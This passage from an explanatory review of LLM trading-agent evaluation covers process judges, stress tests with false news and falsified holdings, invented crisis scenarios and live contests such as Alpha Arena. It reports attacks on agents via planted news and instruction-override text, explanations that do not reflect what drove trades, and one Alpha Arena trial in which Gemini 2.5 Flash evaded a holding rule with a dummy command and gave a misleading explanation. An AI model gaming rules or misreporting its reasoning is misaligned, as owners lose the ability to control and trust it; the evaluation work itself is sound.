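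### What a judge adds once the result is known

A process score is worth obtaining only if it gives the evaluator new information. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* for agents that write software tests, where evaluators can check afterwards whether the work was good.

Each agent had to write a test that would detect a known bug. The evaluator could see what the test had cost to produce and whether it ran and failed on the faulty program, but not whether it would pass once developers fixed the bug and still fail after an unrelated change. Of 722 tests that failed on the faulty program, only 208 met both conditions. The others failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the fix.

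A model judge read the record of each attempt and scored it without knowing any results. Yan and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the scores separated good tests from bad ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good test scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The visible result and the cost together gave an AUC of 0.826.

Judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added at most 0.023 to this, with a margin of error that included zero. A judge with 32 billion parameters added 0.050 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.081). Simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run its own test, captured most of the same information. When the evaluator already had these counts, the large judge added only 0.020, which was indistinguishable from zero under the more cautious of two calculations. Logging an agent's actions is therefore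 a cheap first step before paying for a model to read the logs.

Yan and colleagues then told the large judge the visible result before it scored the same records, and its AUC rose from 0.728 to 0.831. The improvement came from information the evaluator already had, not from a better reading of the agent's work. Showing the judge the correct fix made no clear difference.

Telling the judge the result would probably do more harm with trades than with software tests, because whether a test runs and fails is good evidence of the test's quality, while the profit on one trade is very poor evidence about the decision. A judge that knows the profit may give higher marks to lucky trades, and the process score then repeats the return it was meant to supplement. It is safest to hide every later price from the judge, as AStockArena does with the annotators who list its key facts.

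Yan and colleagues point out that these numbers don't carry over to markets, and 91% of the good tests came from just two software projects. But the judge helped most when the visible result was least informative, which may still be relevant to trading. Among the tests that had failed on the faulty program as intended, 42% of those with above-median scores were good, compared with 17% of the rest. A trading agent's early returns reveal very little, so a capable judge could be more useful at that stage. Testing this would mean scoring agents' records now and comparing the scores with what the agents do in later months.

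### Is the stated reason the real one?

An audit can confirm that an agent's stated reasons are accurate and complete, but this doesn't show that they led to the trade. A language model produces an explanation the same way as any other text, and the explanation can be plausible without matching what led the model to choose the order. If the model writes the order before the reason, the written reason can't have caused it. Even if the reason comes first, the model may already have been likely to choose that order.

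In LiveMACE's rule-following test, two agents followed the rules about equally well but differed widely in how well they explained their decisions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 for following the rules and 0.62 for its explanations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 and 0.88. Zhao and colleagues found that many of DeepSeek's compliant decisions contained little sign of checking the rules, and that some relied on wrong figures for its own holdings. An owner who looked only at the trades would consider the two agents equally dependable, but DeepSeek's explanations give much less reason to expect it to comply next time.

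An evaluator can test a stated reason by taking away the input it refers to:

1. Save everything the model saw when it made the decision.
2. Repeat the decision several times without changes, to see how much it varies by chance.
3. Repeat it several times without the input that the agent cited.
4. Compare the orders.

If hiding an input doesn't change an agent's orders, the agent didn't need that input, whatever reasons it gave. Wang's agents failed this kind of test. They often gave news as a reason, but hiding the headlines barely changed how often they sold stocks with bad news.

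Xue (2026) tried the same with risk reports in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*. Five models made 52 weekly decisions about a US stock index, bitcoin and ether, and separate code cut back any position that broke its limits. In some runs, the models received reports on how often this had happened, on rejected orders and on trading costs. In others, they received reports with false figures or no reports. The table shows the total positions each model wanted towards the end of the test, as a percentage of the account.

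| Model | True reports | False reports | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 89 | 101 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99 | 109 | 117 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 107 | 102 | 102 |

Gemini clearly used the reports. Kimi's target positions were slightly larger with true reports than without any, so if it had explained a cautious trade by citing its risk report, there would be little reason to believe that explanation. GPT-5.5's result is harder to interpret. Its target position was 94% in another run with true reports, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance. Xue's comparison lacks the repeated runs that step 2 requires.

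Removing an input can also mislead when another input carries the same information. An agent may sell after reading a profit warning, but without the warning it may still sell because the price has fallen. The warning would then have been a real reason for the original sale, even though removing it didn't change the trade. Removing the inputs separately and then together helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs.

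A trade can be a bad decision even when the stated reasons for it are true. In another of Xue's experiments, GPT-5.5 chose positions in 51 US stocks every hour. At one point it proposed putting a combined 160% of the account into Alphabet's two classes of shares, whose prices move almost identically (a correlation of 0.994). The main reason it gave for each position was the recent rise in that share's price. Each reason might pass a fact check, but the two positions together were one large bet on a single company. The risk layer cut them to less than 10% of the account. An auditor who reviews trades one at a time can miss this kind of concentration, so the audit also has to cover the whole portfolio.

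Written reasons may help warn of losses even if they aren't the true cause of a trade. Xue tested whether software could distinguish the decisions just before a large loss from ordinary ones. The software was right 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, when it used the text of the agents' plans, but only 55% to 61% of the time when it used the positions they wanted. Guessing would give 50%. But decisions made a week or two apart respond to similar prices and so tend to have similar wording, which the software could use to group them even if the text contained no warning. In a fair test, the software would have to predict losses that had not yet happened.

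### The case for judging by performance alone

Because of these difficulties, some researchers prefer to judge agents by their results. Yuan and colleagues recommend performance-based measures over model judges where possible, because the trading scores in their comparison hardly depended on the judge. An agent can also learn to write explanations that auditors like, whereas it is hard to make a return sound better than it is. Audits depend on their designers' view of good research, too. Claude Opus 4.5 often failed AStockArena's evidence checks but still earned the most, so perhaps the checks penalized it for ignoring facts that didn't matter.

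That last point is a serious one, because the random replays only weakly support a link between evidence gaps and poor returns. But the 0.3-point difference between judges shows only that the trading score is consistent, not that it measures good decisions. Judges can agree on a trade's result even if that result doesn't reflect the skill behind it. In LiveMACE, the models' ranking by return kept changing during the test, with 19 to 29 reversals between pairs of models in the different versions, compared with 0 to 8 for the process scores, so a ranking by return depends heavily on the day the test ends. The process scores' stability doesn't prove that they are right, since it comes partly from averaging over many decisions, and a judge with a constant bias would also give stable scores.

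Returns also don't show whether an agent followed its owner's rules. In the rule-following test, GPT-5.4 gained 5.74% and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.77%, but DeepSeek kept all its hard rules in 88% of rounds and GPT-5.4 in only 68%. GPT-5.4's most common violation was exceeding the limit of 15% of the account in a single asset, often because it miscalculated the sum of its new order and its existing holding. A few lines of code can find this violation in the records after a single trade. The records are direct evidence of whether an agent obeys its limits and reports its trades correctly, so checking these doesn't require a judge model.

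Evaluators who use either method have to watch for agents that do almost nothing. GPT-5.1 never traded in AStockArena, so it had no trades to audit. In TraderBench, seven of the twelve models got nearly the same trading score whether or not the researchers had manipulated the prices, which would look like robustness from the scores alone. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models were following a fixed strategy, such as hardly trading at all.

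## How do agents cope with false data, attack and unfamiliar markets?

An agent that trades sensibly in an ordinary month may still fail when a data feed breaks, somebody plants a false story, or prices move in unprecedented ways. Evaluators use stress tests to look for these failures, and some financial rules already require such tests for conventional trading programs. The tester changes only one thing and compares the result with a run without the change. If an agent keeps its shares in the original run but sells them when one false headline is added, the headline probably caused the sale.

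It is only the likely cause because a language model can trade differently in two identical runs. The tester therefore has to repeat both versions and compare averages:

effect = average result with the disturbance − average result without it

The comparison should cover decisions as well as profits. If an agent sells its shares because of a false report and the market happens to fall the next day, the agent avoids a loss, and the false report would seem to have helped if only returns were compared.

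### False news and false holdings

Yan and colleagues designed TradeTrap to disturb four parts of an agent: gathering prices and news, forming a strategy, tracking cash and holdings, and placing orders. They report attacks on the first three. An adaptive agent, which chose its own steps, and a procedural agent, which followed a fixed sequence, each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks through one month of recorded prices. The table shows their percentage returns for the month.

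| Disturbance | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, disturbed | Procedural, clean | Procedural, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.59 | 5.26 | not reported | 5.83 |
| Prompt with its signals reversed | 7.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Invented trades in the stored history | 7.81 | 1.88 | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| False reading of current holdings | 7.81 | 9.83 | 0.91 | −61.02 |

The false reading of holdings did by far the most damage. It always showed the procedural agent owning a stock, so the agent kept selling it. The test allowed short selling, and the repeated sales built up a short position worth several times the account while the market rose. Even so, the agent's Sharpe ratio was 1.98, which would look respectable in a ranking. This can happen because the ratio uses a simple average of returns. An account that falls by 90% and then gains 200% has an average return of +55% but has lost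 70% of its money.

The adaptive agent got the opposite false reading, which always showed that it did not own the stock. It kept buying, and its largest position grew from 39% of the account to 63%. Its return went up, so an owner looking only at profit would have thought the agent had improved.

In another test, a compromised data tool reported that Microsoft and Apple shares had crashed, then reported a rebound the next day. The agent bought during the false crash and sold everything during the false rebound. On the third day, the agent did nothing, and its reasoning still listed nine Apple shares it had already sold.

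TradeTrap reports one figure per condition, covers a single month and leaves out trading costs. A 61% loss is too large to attribute to chance, but without repeated runs, a fall from 0.91% to 0.57% could be chance. Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.83% return under false news as close to its clean return, yet every clean return they report for it is below 1%. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) notes that these attacks require access to the agent's internal tools. But ordinary faults, such as the falsely confirmed tool calls that Barton and colleagues found, can have the same effect. Owners should therefore test how an agent handles incorrect records of its holdings, even if no attacker could access those records.

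An attacker needs no special access to publish a false story. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested how such stories affect a trading agent, using about 10,000 decisions covering 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, while text written to override its instructions changed it only 14% of the time. An agent can ignore an order to abandon its strategy, but false news is harder to ignore because acting on news is part of that strategy.

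Any change in the action or the number of shares counted as a success, so some of the 62% could be ordinary variation. But that variation would have raised the 14% too, so it can't explain most of the difference. Larger models helped only partly. GPT-4o resisted some kinds of manipulation completely, but made-up facts still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5 did no better. Success also varied with what the agent was about to do, so an agent that resists a false report when about to buy may accept it when about to hold.

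Famous hoaxes make poor test cases because the model may remember them. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. When Wang and Saxena (2026) showed this message to Gemini 3.5 Flash in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the model sold its shares in 28% of decisions. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held its shares, usually replying that the report needed confirmation. But all three models in the study sold everything, every time, after reading a version of the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000.

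### When a steady score means inaction

TraderBench, by Yuan and colleagues, manipulates prices instead of news. Its agents trade cryptocurrency on four versions of the same historical data. The first is unaltered, and the second adds random price noise of 2% and occasional spikes in trading volume. The third also alters trends and adds false breakouts, where a price seems to leave its usual range but then returns. The fourth adds false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score combines return (35%), Sharpe ratio (30%), the share of winning trades (20%) and drawdown (15%).

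Seven of the twelve models scored between 32 and 34 on every version, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that these seven hardly traded. Manipulated signals can't mislead an agent that doesn't use signals, but such an agent also can't respond to a real change in the market.

Of the five models that traded actively, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 stayed close to 47 throughout. Gemma 3 27B had the best score on clean data, 62.7, but dropped to 34.2 with noisy prices. GPT-4o rose from 43.1 on clean data to 49.1 with planted false signals. There is no obvious reason why false signals would help, and with only six cryptocurrency tasks, the increase may be luck.

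Including true signals in a test shows whether an agent is resilient or merely inactive. An agent that sells after 5% of false profit warnings can tell them from genuine ones if it sells after 90% of the genuine ones, but it is ignoring the news if it sells after only 5% of those too. Wang and Saxena similarly recommend comparing defenses against fake news at a fixed rate of false alarms.

### What published designs leave out

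An evaluator can also check an agent's design for missing protections before running it. Wang and Saxena selected 15 trading agent designs from a review of 127 papers and rated each on nine measures. Four concern robustness, meaning whether the agent can anticipate a crash, react quickly, limit its losses and recover afterwards. The other five concern security: false information, manipulated prompts, misuse of tools, corrupted memory, and the harm a compromised agent could do to others.

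No design earned full credit on any robustness measure, and 39 of the 60 robustness ratings were the lowest possible. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. In TradingAgents, the most widely used design, a decision took more than four minutes even in the fastest configuration. Nine of the 75 security ratings were full marks, but always because the design lacked the component that the rating covered, such as long-term memory that an attacker could corrupt.

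These ratings are based on what the papers describe, and a paper may leave out a protection that the software has. Wang and Saxena therefore had Claude Sonnet 5.5 audit the seven designs whose code was published, three times each, with further checks on its findings. The code's rating matched the paper's in 39 of 63 cases, was better in 21 and was worse in 3.

Ten of the 21 improvements arose because the published code never places orders, so the danger returns once someone connects it to a broker. All three worse ratings belong to QuantAgent, whose paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss that the code doesn't contain. None of the seven programs enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

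Reading papers and code can therefore show that a protection is missing, but not how often the agent would need it or whether an existing one works in difficult conditions. It also reveals little about commercial products, because their operators can add their own controls, as Barton and colleagues did when they capped trade sizes.

### Nine invented futures

History contains few crises to test on, and a model may have memorized all of them. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses nine invented futures that run from July 2026 to the end of 2035. Each centers on a different crisis, such as nuclear escalation, a sovereign debt crisis, a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz or a pandemic. Three AI research agents proposed the scenarios and reviewed one another's work over three rounds.

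Each future has four or five stages, with prices planned for the end of each stage. A formula fills in the days between:

log price on day u = straight line from start to end + σ × (B(u) − (u ÷ T) × B(T))

B is a random walk, T is the length of the stage in days, and σ sets the size of the daily swings. On the last day, u = T, so the random part is zero and the price equals its planned value.

The agents saw data only up to the current simulated date. Every ten trading days they could rearrange a portfolio of 15 assets, which included stock indices, gold, oil, bitcoin and positions on government bond yields. They had to stay fully invested and couldn't sell short. Luo and colleagues tested two designs, FactorMiner and AlphaCrafter. Both use a language model to invent formulas that predict returns, and they keep the best ones in a library that guides their trades. Each design ran on GPT-5.6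 Terra and on DeepSeek V4 Flash, for a total of 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 runs.

Luo and colleagues froze what each agent had learned by July 2026, then ranked the agents by testing it on market data from 2020 to 2026.

| Agent | Rank on past data | Median rank in the futures | Average return in the futures | Futures in which it beat equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner, DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 29.7% | 0 of 9 |
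| AlphaCrafter, Terra | 2 | 3 | 40.6% | 0 of 9 |
| FactorMiner, Terra | 3 | 1 | 77.8% | 4 of 9 |
| AlphaCrafter, DeepSeek | 4 | 2 | 49.4% | 1 of 9 |

They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which for four agents is

correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 10

The historical ranking reversed completely in the energy crisis, giving a correlation of −1. The median correlation across the nine futures was −0.80, and the historical winner came first in only one of them.

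That result is weaker than it sounds. Four agents can finish in only 24 different orders, and 4 of these give a correlation of −0.8 or lower, so a single future has a one in six chance of producing a correlation that low by luck. All nine futures involve the same four agents, so they aren't independent confirmations. When Luo and colleagues ranked by Sharpe ratio, the median correlation was only −0.20. The replay also used the data the agents had learned from, so it favored whichever agent had fitted the past most closely. The experiment shows that such a ranking may not carry over to new conditions, but not that rankings usually reverse.

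Equal weighting, a rule that splits the money equally among the 15 assets and rebalances every ten trading days, gained 70.2% on average and beat 31 of the 36 runs. A rule that put more money into less volatile assets also beat 31. An owner who checked only whether the agents made money would have seen that nearly all of them did, but not that a simple rule usually made more.

However, the way Luo and colleagues built the futures may favor equal weighting. Buying the same 15 assets and never rebalancing gained only 22.0% and beat just 3 runs. Rebalancing sells what has risen and buys what has fallen, which raises returns when prices reverse. Suppose a portfolio is half cash and half an asset that doubles and then halves. It ends where it started without rebalancing, but gains 12.5% if it is rebalanced to equal halves after the asset doubles. In these futures, the random swings always cancel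 out by the end of a stage, which builds in reversals that a real market doesn't guarantee. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the size of the gap as an estimate for real markets.

### The run that stopped researching

AlphaCrafter on DeepSeek gained 86.3% in the energy crisis, the best result of any agent in that future. But its library of formulas was empty by the end, because the agent repeatedly deleted those that no longer met its quality standard and kept none in most of its later reviews.

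Its records nevertheless continued to cite three formulas from a fallback file that the agent had last updated in 2031. The agent had saved a newer selection in a different folder, which the program's trading code did not read. A rule that capped each asset at 22% then cut all 15 to the same size, and the program scaled them to a fifteenth each. The agent was therefore following the equal-weighting rule for nearly the whole run. That rule gained 93.2% in the same future when applied on purpose.

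None of this was visible in the profit. Luo and colleagues found the fault because they had separately recorded the library, the portfolio the agent claimed to be using and its actual holdings, and the three didn't match.

### Does it matter that the futures are invented?

It's unclear how likely these futures are. The AI agents that wrote them estimated their plausibility, from 8–12% for the nuclear scenario to 40–50% for a technological split between countries, but the benchmark doesn't use these guesses. No outside experts checked the scenarios, and the daily swings don't follow measured correlations between assets. The average gain of 70.2% is therefore not a forecast, and 31 out of 36 is not the probability that equal weighting will beat an agent.

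The objection is much weaker when a test uncovers a specific weakness. A program that saves a file in one folder and looks for it in another has a fault, however unlikely a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz may be. FactorMiner on DeepSeek fell 53.8% from its peak in the pandemic scenario, which shows that its design does not prevent such a fall. However, the test forced it to stay invested, and an equally weighted portfolio fell 34.4% in the same scenario.

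Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an agent that survives nine invented crises may fail in a tenth, and a developer could choose nine easy ones. Luo and colleagues reduced the risk of choosing easy crises by keeping every scenario their agents proposed. But they ran each agent only once per scenario, so some of the differences between agents may come from chance rather than the crisis.

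### Different trades from the same data

Agents can be unstable even when the tester changes nothing. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that models produced completely different sequences of trades on identical data, even with the randomness setting at zero. Some bought right after selling, and prompt rules such as a minimum holding period didn't fully stop this.

*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 450 pairs of runs with identical starting prompts. The first replies matched in 44.9% of pairs. The full sequences of 24 decisions matched in 19.8%, although this figure also reflects a difference in how the simulation filled orders. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) tests narrower questions, and two runs of the same model on identical data reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time,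 depending on the model.

Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from their live fleet and found that choices that varied between repeats performed as well as choices that stayed the same. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), the returns of two agents with fixed strategies usually varied by about one percentage point or less across three runs. Variation is still a problem for an owner who expects the same instructions to carry the same risk.

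Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, attribute much of the instability to "uniform trust", in which agents treat everything they retrieve as equally reliable. They tested trading agents on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia in early 2024. An agent that used only market data gained 33.1%, and adding companies' financial statements, news and social media lowered its return and increased its drawdown. They also had 19 people at Harvard make the same kind of decisions, with information arriving in stages. People's early choices usually matched their final ones, while the models often changed their decisions as they went.

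Their remedy has several models gather information separately and gives more weight to claims on which the models agree:

consensus score = α × share of reports that contain the claim + (1 − α) × similarity of the wording and numbers

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. With this filter, the agents reversed themselves less often, and their average return rose from about 10% to 26%. The maximum drawdown also rose, from about 3% to 8%, so the return per point of drawdown hardly changed. Much of the gain may therefore have come from taking larger positions. In a 2026 forward test, Li and colleagues report better returns with less risk than the other methods, but the test lasted only seven weeks and used the same three stocks.

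Models can also agree on a false claim if they have all read the same false story. In Wang and Saxena's fake-news tests, 74% of attacks still succeeded when agents debated one another. Checking a story against an independent source is better confirmation than having another model read it.

### What a limit outside the model would stop

A limit in code would have contained the worst result in TradeTrap. If the code had capped short positions at 20% of the account, a 10% rise in the stock would have cost about 2% of the account. But the limit has to take its figures from the broker or exchange, because a limit that used the agent's false reading would have let every sale through.

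Limits do less against a series of poor trades. With the reversed prompt, TradeTrap's adaptive agent made 391 trades, up from 47, and at one point had almost all its money in a single stock. A position cap would have prevented that concentration, but a rule that stops trading after a 10% loss would not have taken effect, because the largest drawdown was 8.1%. The agent's missed gains and AlphaCrafter's empty library would not have triggered a loss limit either, since neither shows up as a loss.

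A loss limit can also act too late. An agent that sells all its shares because of a false headline hasn't lost much when it places the order, and by the time the price recovers, it no longer owns them. Preventing this requires checking the news or capping how much the agent can sell at once.

The effect of a loss limit also depends on whether it stops the agent from trading or sells its shares. Wang and Saxena tested both versions in a simulated market where hundreds of agents traded the same stock. When the limit stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss, the agents no longer made price shocks that began elsewhere noticeably worse. When it sold the agent's shares at the same threshold, each wave of sales pushed other agents over their limits, and in 400 of 450 shocks the price fell by more than half. Stopping an agent from trading prevents new mistakes, but the account keeps its shares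 and can go on losing money on them, so the owner also needs a cap on the size of each position from the start.

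## What has happened when agents traded live?

AI agents have traded on live markets in several public contests and in two large fleets run by one company, and some owners have described what their own agents did. In Alpha Arena, the best known of the contests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with $10,000. Shortly before its bitcoin trade closed on 20 October 2025, its account had reached $12,296, a gain of 23% in less than three days. Two weeks later, the account was down almost a third from the original $10,000.

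### Alpha Arena's first season

The six models in Nof1's contest each traded with $10,000 of real money from 18 October to 3 November 2025, using identical instructions and data. They traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts have no expiry date and allow leverage, which was limited to 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the contest. The agents received no news and no history of their earlier decisions. Once they opened a position, they could hold or close it but not change its size.

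Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* give different final results. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared the set that ForkLog reports.

| Model | Final balance, Protos | Final balance, ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
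| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The two outlets report balances for Claude, Grok and Gemini that differ by more than $1,000, and they rank Grok and Gemini in opposite order. Neither outlet explains why, but Hyperliquid's trades are public, so anyone could check the figures. In both versions, only two models made money and the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30%.

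Frequent trading explains only part of the losses. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees on 238 trades but lost $5,671, so it would have lost more than $4,300 even without fees. Qwen made only 43 trades but paid more in fees, $1,654, because its positions were much larger. Those fees were over 40% of what it would otherwise have earned.

The results also depended heavily on the closing date. On 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. A week later, Qwen had lost most of that gain and DeepSeek nearly all of it.

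In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the random traders did as well as the best model had done at that high point. But Alpha Arena had six entrants, and at least one of six independent random traders would do that well about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶), so even the doubled accounts were no evidence of skill.

Nof1 learned more from how the models behaved than from how they ranked. Claude rarely bet on prices falling, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Qwen took the largest positions. It also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but confidence seemed unrelated to results. The same patterns had appeared in several trial runs before the contest, so they are better established than the ranking.

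More worryingly, an agent in one of those trials got around a rule and submitted an explanation that did not match its internal reasoning. Nof1 had temporarily barred agents from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, complained about the rule in its internal reasoning, then issued a command to set a new trading plan, gave a neutral explanation for it, and went back to holding. The command reset the count without changing anything, so the agent followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose.

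### A second round, with stocks

Nof1 ran a follow-up, season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models each entered four simultaneous contests, with $10,000 per contest. They traded crypto tokens that track the Nasdaq-100 index and six large US technology companies. The first contest was a baseline, the second required defensive trading, the third showed the agents how their rivals were doing, and the fourth allowed high leverage.

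Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the accounts together lost about a third of their money. Grok 4.20 won, gaining 12% on average. ForkLog quotes Azhang as saying Grok made money in all four contests, which leaves two profitable results among the other 28.

If the six profitable results had been distributed at random, one model would have received four of them about once in 300 attempts. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the four results shouldn't be counted as separate successes, because the contests covered the same stocks over the same two weeks. One lucky tendency, such as trading rarely, could have made money in all of them. Most of the gain also came from a single contest. Sina reports that Grok returned 34.6% in the contest where agents could see their rivals'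 results, so its other three returns averaged less than 5%.

In that contest, Grok made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418, or about a hundred a day, with the same prompt. An owner who keeps a prompt but changes the model may therefore get an agent that trades nine times as often.

Newer models have since replaced every entrant in both rounds. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Nof1 was preparing a second season in which agents could search the web, use more data and reason for longer. That season had still not started in late November, according to Sina.

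### Other live contests

Agent Market Arena uses simulated money at live prices. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) used it to test four agent designs with several models each. The agents made one decision a day about Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. After two months, the researchers concluded that an agent's design mattered more than its model.

Some of their own figures don't fit this well. One design gained 40.8% trading Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 but only 10.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also highlight the GPT-4.1 version's Sharpe ratio of 6.47, but that mostly reflects two very good months for Tesla. Simply holding the shares gave a ratio of 6.00 and a higher return, 46.9%. The models they tested were even older than those in Alpha Arena.

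A more recent contest covered currencies, precious metals and a US stock index. It began in April 2026, and HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) gives the results after six weeks. Ten models started with $100,000 each, though the announcement doesn't make clear whether the money was real. Qwen3.5 Plus had the highest return, a gain of 9.9%, although one passage gives the highest return to Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades, Qwen and Kimi made between 500 and 800, and Grok made about 200. The school found no general link between trading more and earning more.

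The blog Flat Circle has tracked 11 contests of this kind. Bloomberg reports that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. The median is more informative than the best result because one lucky entrant can't change it much. However, many of the contests used the same models in similar markets, so they are not 11 independent tests.

Public contests may underestimate what agents can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the same agents should perform better inside a good hedge fund, with private research and faster execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no trading bot with a lasting edge, but expects that anyone who finds one will keep it secret. If he is right, public results come mostly from agents that don't work. Poor public results therefore don't prove that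 no agent can trade well, but neither argument gives an owner a reason to trust a particular one.

A few weeks of trading can show how often an agent trades, how much it borrows and which way it tends to bet, because evidence about these habits builds up within days. That isn't long enough to establish skill, but it can show that an agent is unsafe. In Alpha Arena, GPT-5 lost about 60% of its account in 17 days, so nothing in the harness limited losses to half of the money.

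### Two fleets from one company

The longest live record comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), which built two platforms where users set up their own trading agents. Barton and colleagues, who work at DXRG, describe the agents on both platforms in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*.

DXRG has an interest in the findings because it develops the software around the models, and the paper's main conclusion is that this software affects trading more than the model does. It has also released only summary data from the second fleet. But Barton and colleagues also report unfavorable results. Neither fleet showed any ability to predict prices, and they list three of their own earlier findings that they had to retract.

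In February and March 2026, the first fleet's 3,505 accounts traded 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) with their users' own money. All the agents used the same Qwen model. Each user set five sliders for settings such as risk and trading activity, and could add a strategy in plain English.

Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit, and the median account kept 49% of its value. The conditions were deliberately harsh. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%, and the platform regularly eliminated the weakest coin.

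Users withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, even though the median account lost half. Large accounts may have done better than small ones, a few accounts may have won a great deal, or users may have withdrawn money that their agents had never traded. The paper doesn't establish which, so the median describes the typical account but not the average return on the money deposited.

Users who gave concrete, numerical instructions made a profit 4.2 times as often as the median. The most successful group was the 87 users who used only the sliders and buttons and never chatted with their agent. Of these, 41% made money. Users chose their own approach, and those who gave precise instructions may have been more careful in other ways, so the instructions may not be why they did better. The group of 87 is also small, and Barton and colleagues singled it out because it had done best.

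### Herding

The agents used the same model and the same market data, and they often made the same trade at the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought a coin called FEET within one hour, with 441 purchases in the busiest minute. Of the 908 accounts that bought on its launch day, 82 still held the coin when Barton and colleagues checked, and 89% of those were losing money on it.

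Their holdings also became more alike. Barton and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = coins that both accounts hold ÷ coins that at least one of them holds

Two accounts that each hold three coins score 0.2 if they have one coin in common and 0.5 if they have two. The average score over all pairs of accounts rose from 0.30 to 0.47 during the three weeks.

Agents also sold in clusters, with 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts in the fleet sold within ten minutes. Ten accounts is a small number for a fleet of this size, so many of these episodes may have been harmless, but one coin had a run of 438 sales, typically 9.5 seconds apart. Other traders were usually active on the opposite side, as 93% of the agents' trades took place in a five-minute period that contained both purchases and sales.

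No test of a single account can detect the danger of herding. An agent may keep each position small and still face a falling price because hundreds of copies of it are selling the same coin.

### A comparison with human traders

The second fleet traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June 2026. Barton and colleagues' data run to 15 August, when around 100 agents were active, almost all built on the model Qwen3.7 Plus. Most had $10,000 of simulated money to trade at live prices, and a few traded real money.

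In mid-July, no user had an overall profit. By 26 July, the fleet had lost $217,000. Without fees, it would have lost $148,000, so fees account for only about a third of the loss.

Barton and colleagues compared the agents with human traders on the same exchange in the days up to 15 August.

| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per completed trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
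| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| New positions that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |
| Median time in a position | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The nine-point gap in winning trades could easily be due to chance. The agents made 353 trades over four days, and Barton and colleagues warn that treating same-day trades as independent makes their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the standard error of the agents' 41% is about 6.5 percentage points. The gap between 15% and 53% of accounts is much harder to attribute to chance.

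But the human traders may not be typical. They came from the exchange's leaderboard and had between $1,000 and $100,000 in their accounts, so the sample leaves out anyone whose losses had taken them below $1,000. The agents also bet on rising prices more often than the humans did, so a few days of falling prices would have hurt the agents more even if they chose their coins equally well.

The agents would probably have lost more with real money, because the simulation left out slippage and funding costs and let losing positions run about twice as far as Hyperliquid would before liquidating them.

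### Leverage that ignored volatility

The agents in the second fleet didn't use less leverage on more volatile coins, as a careful trader would. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had moved over the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5x in every group, although the most volatile coins were 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest.

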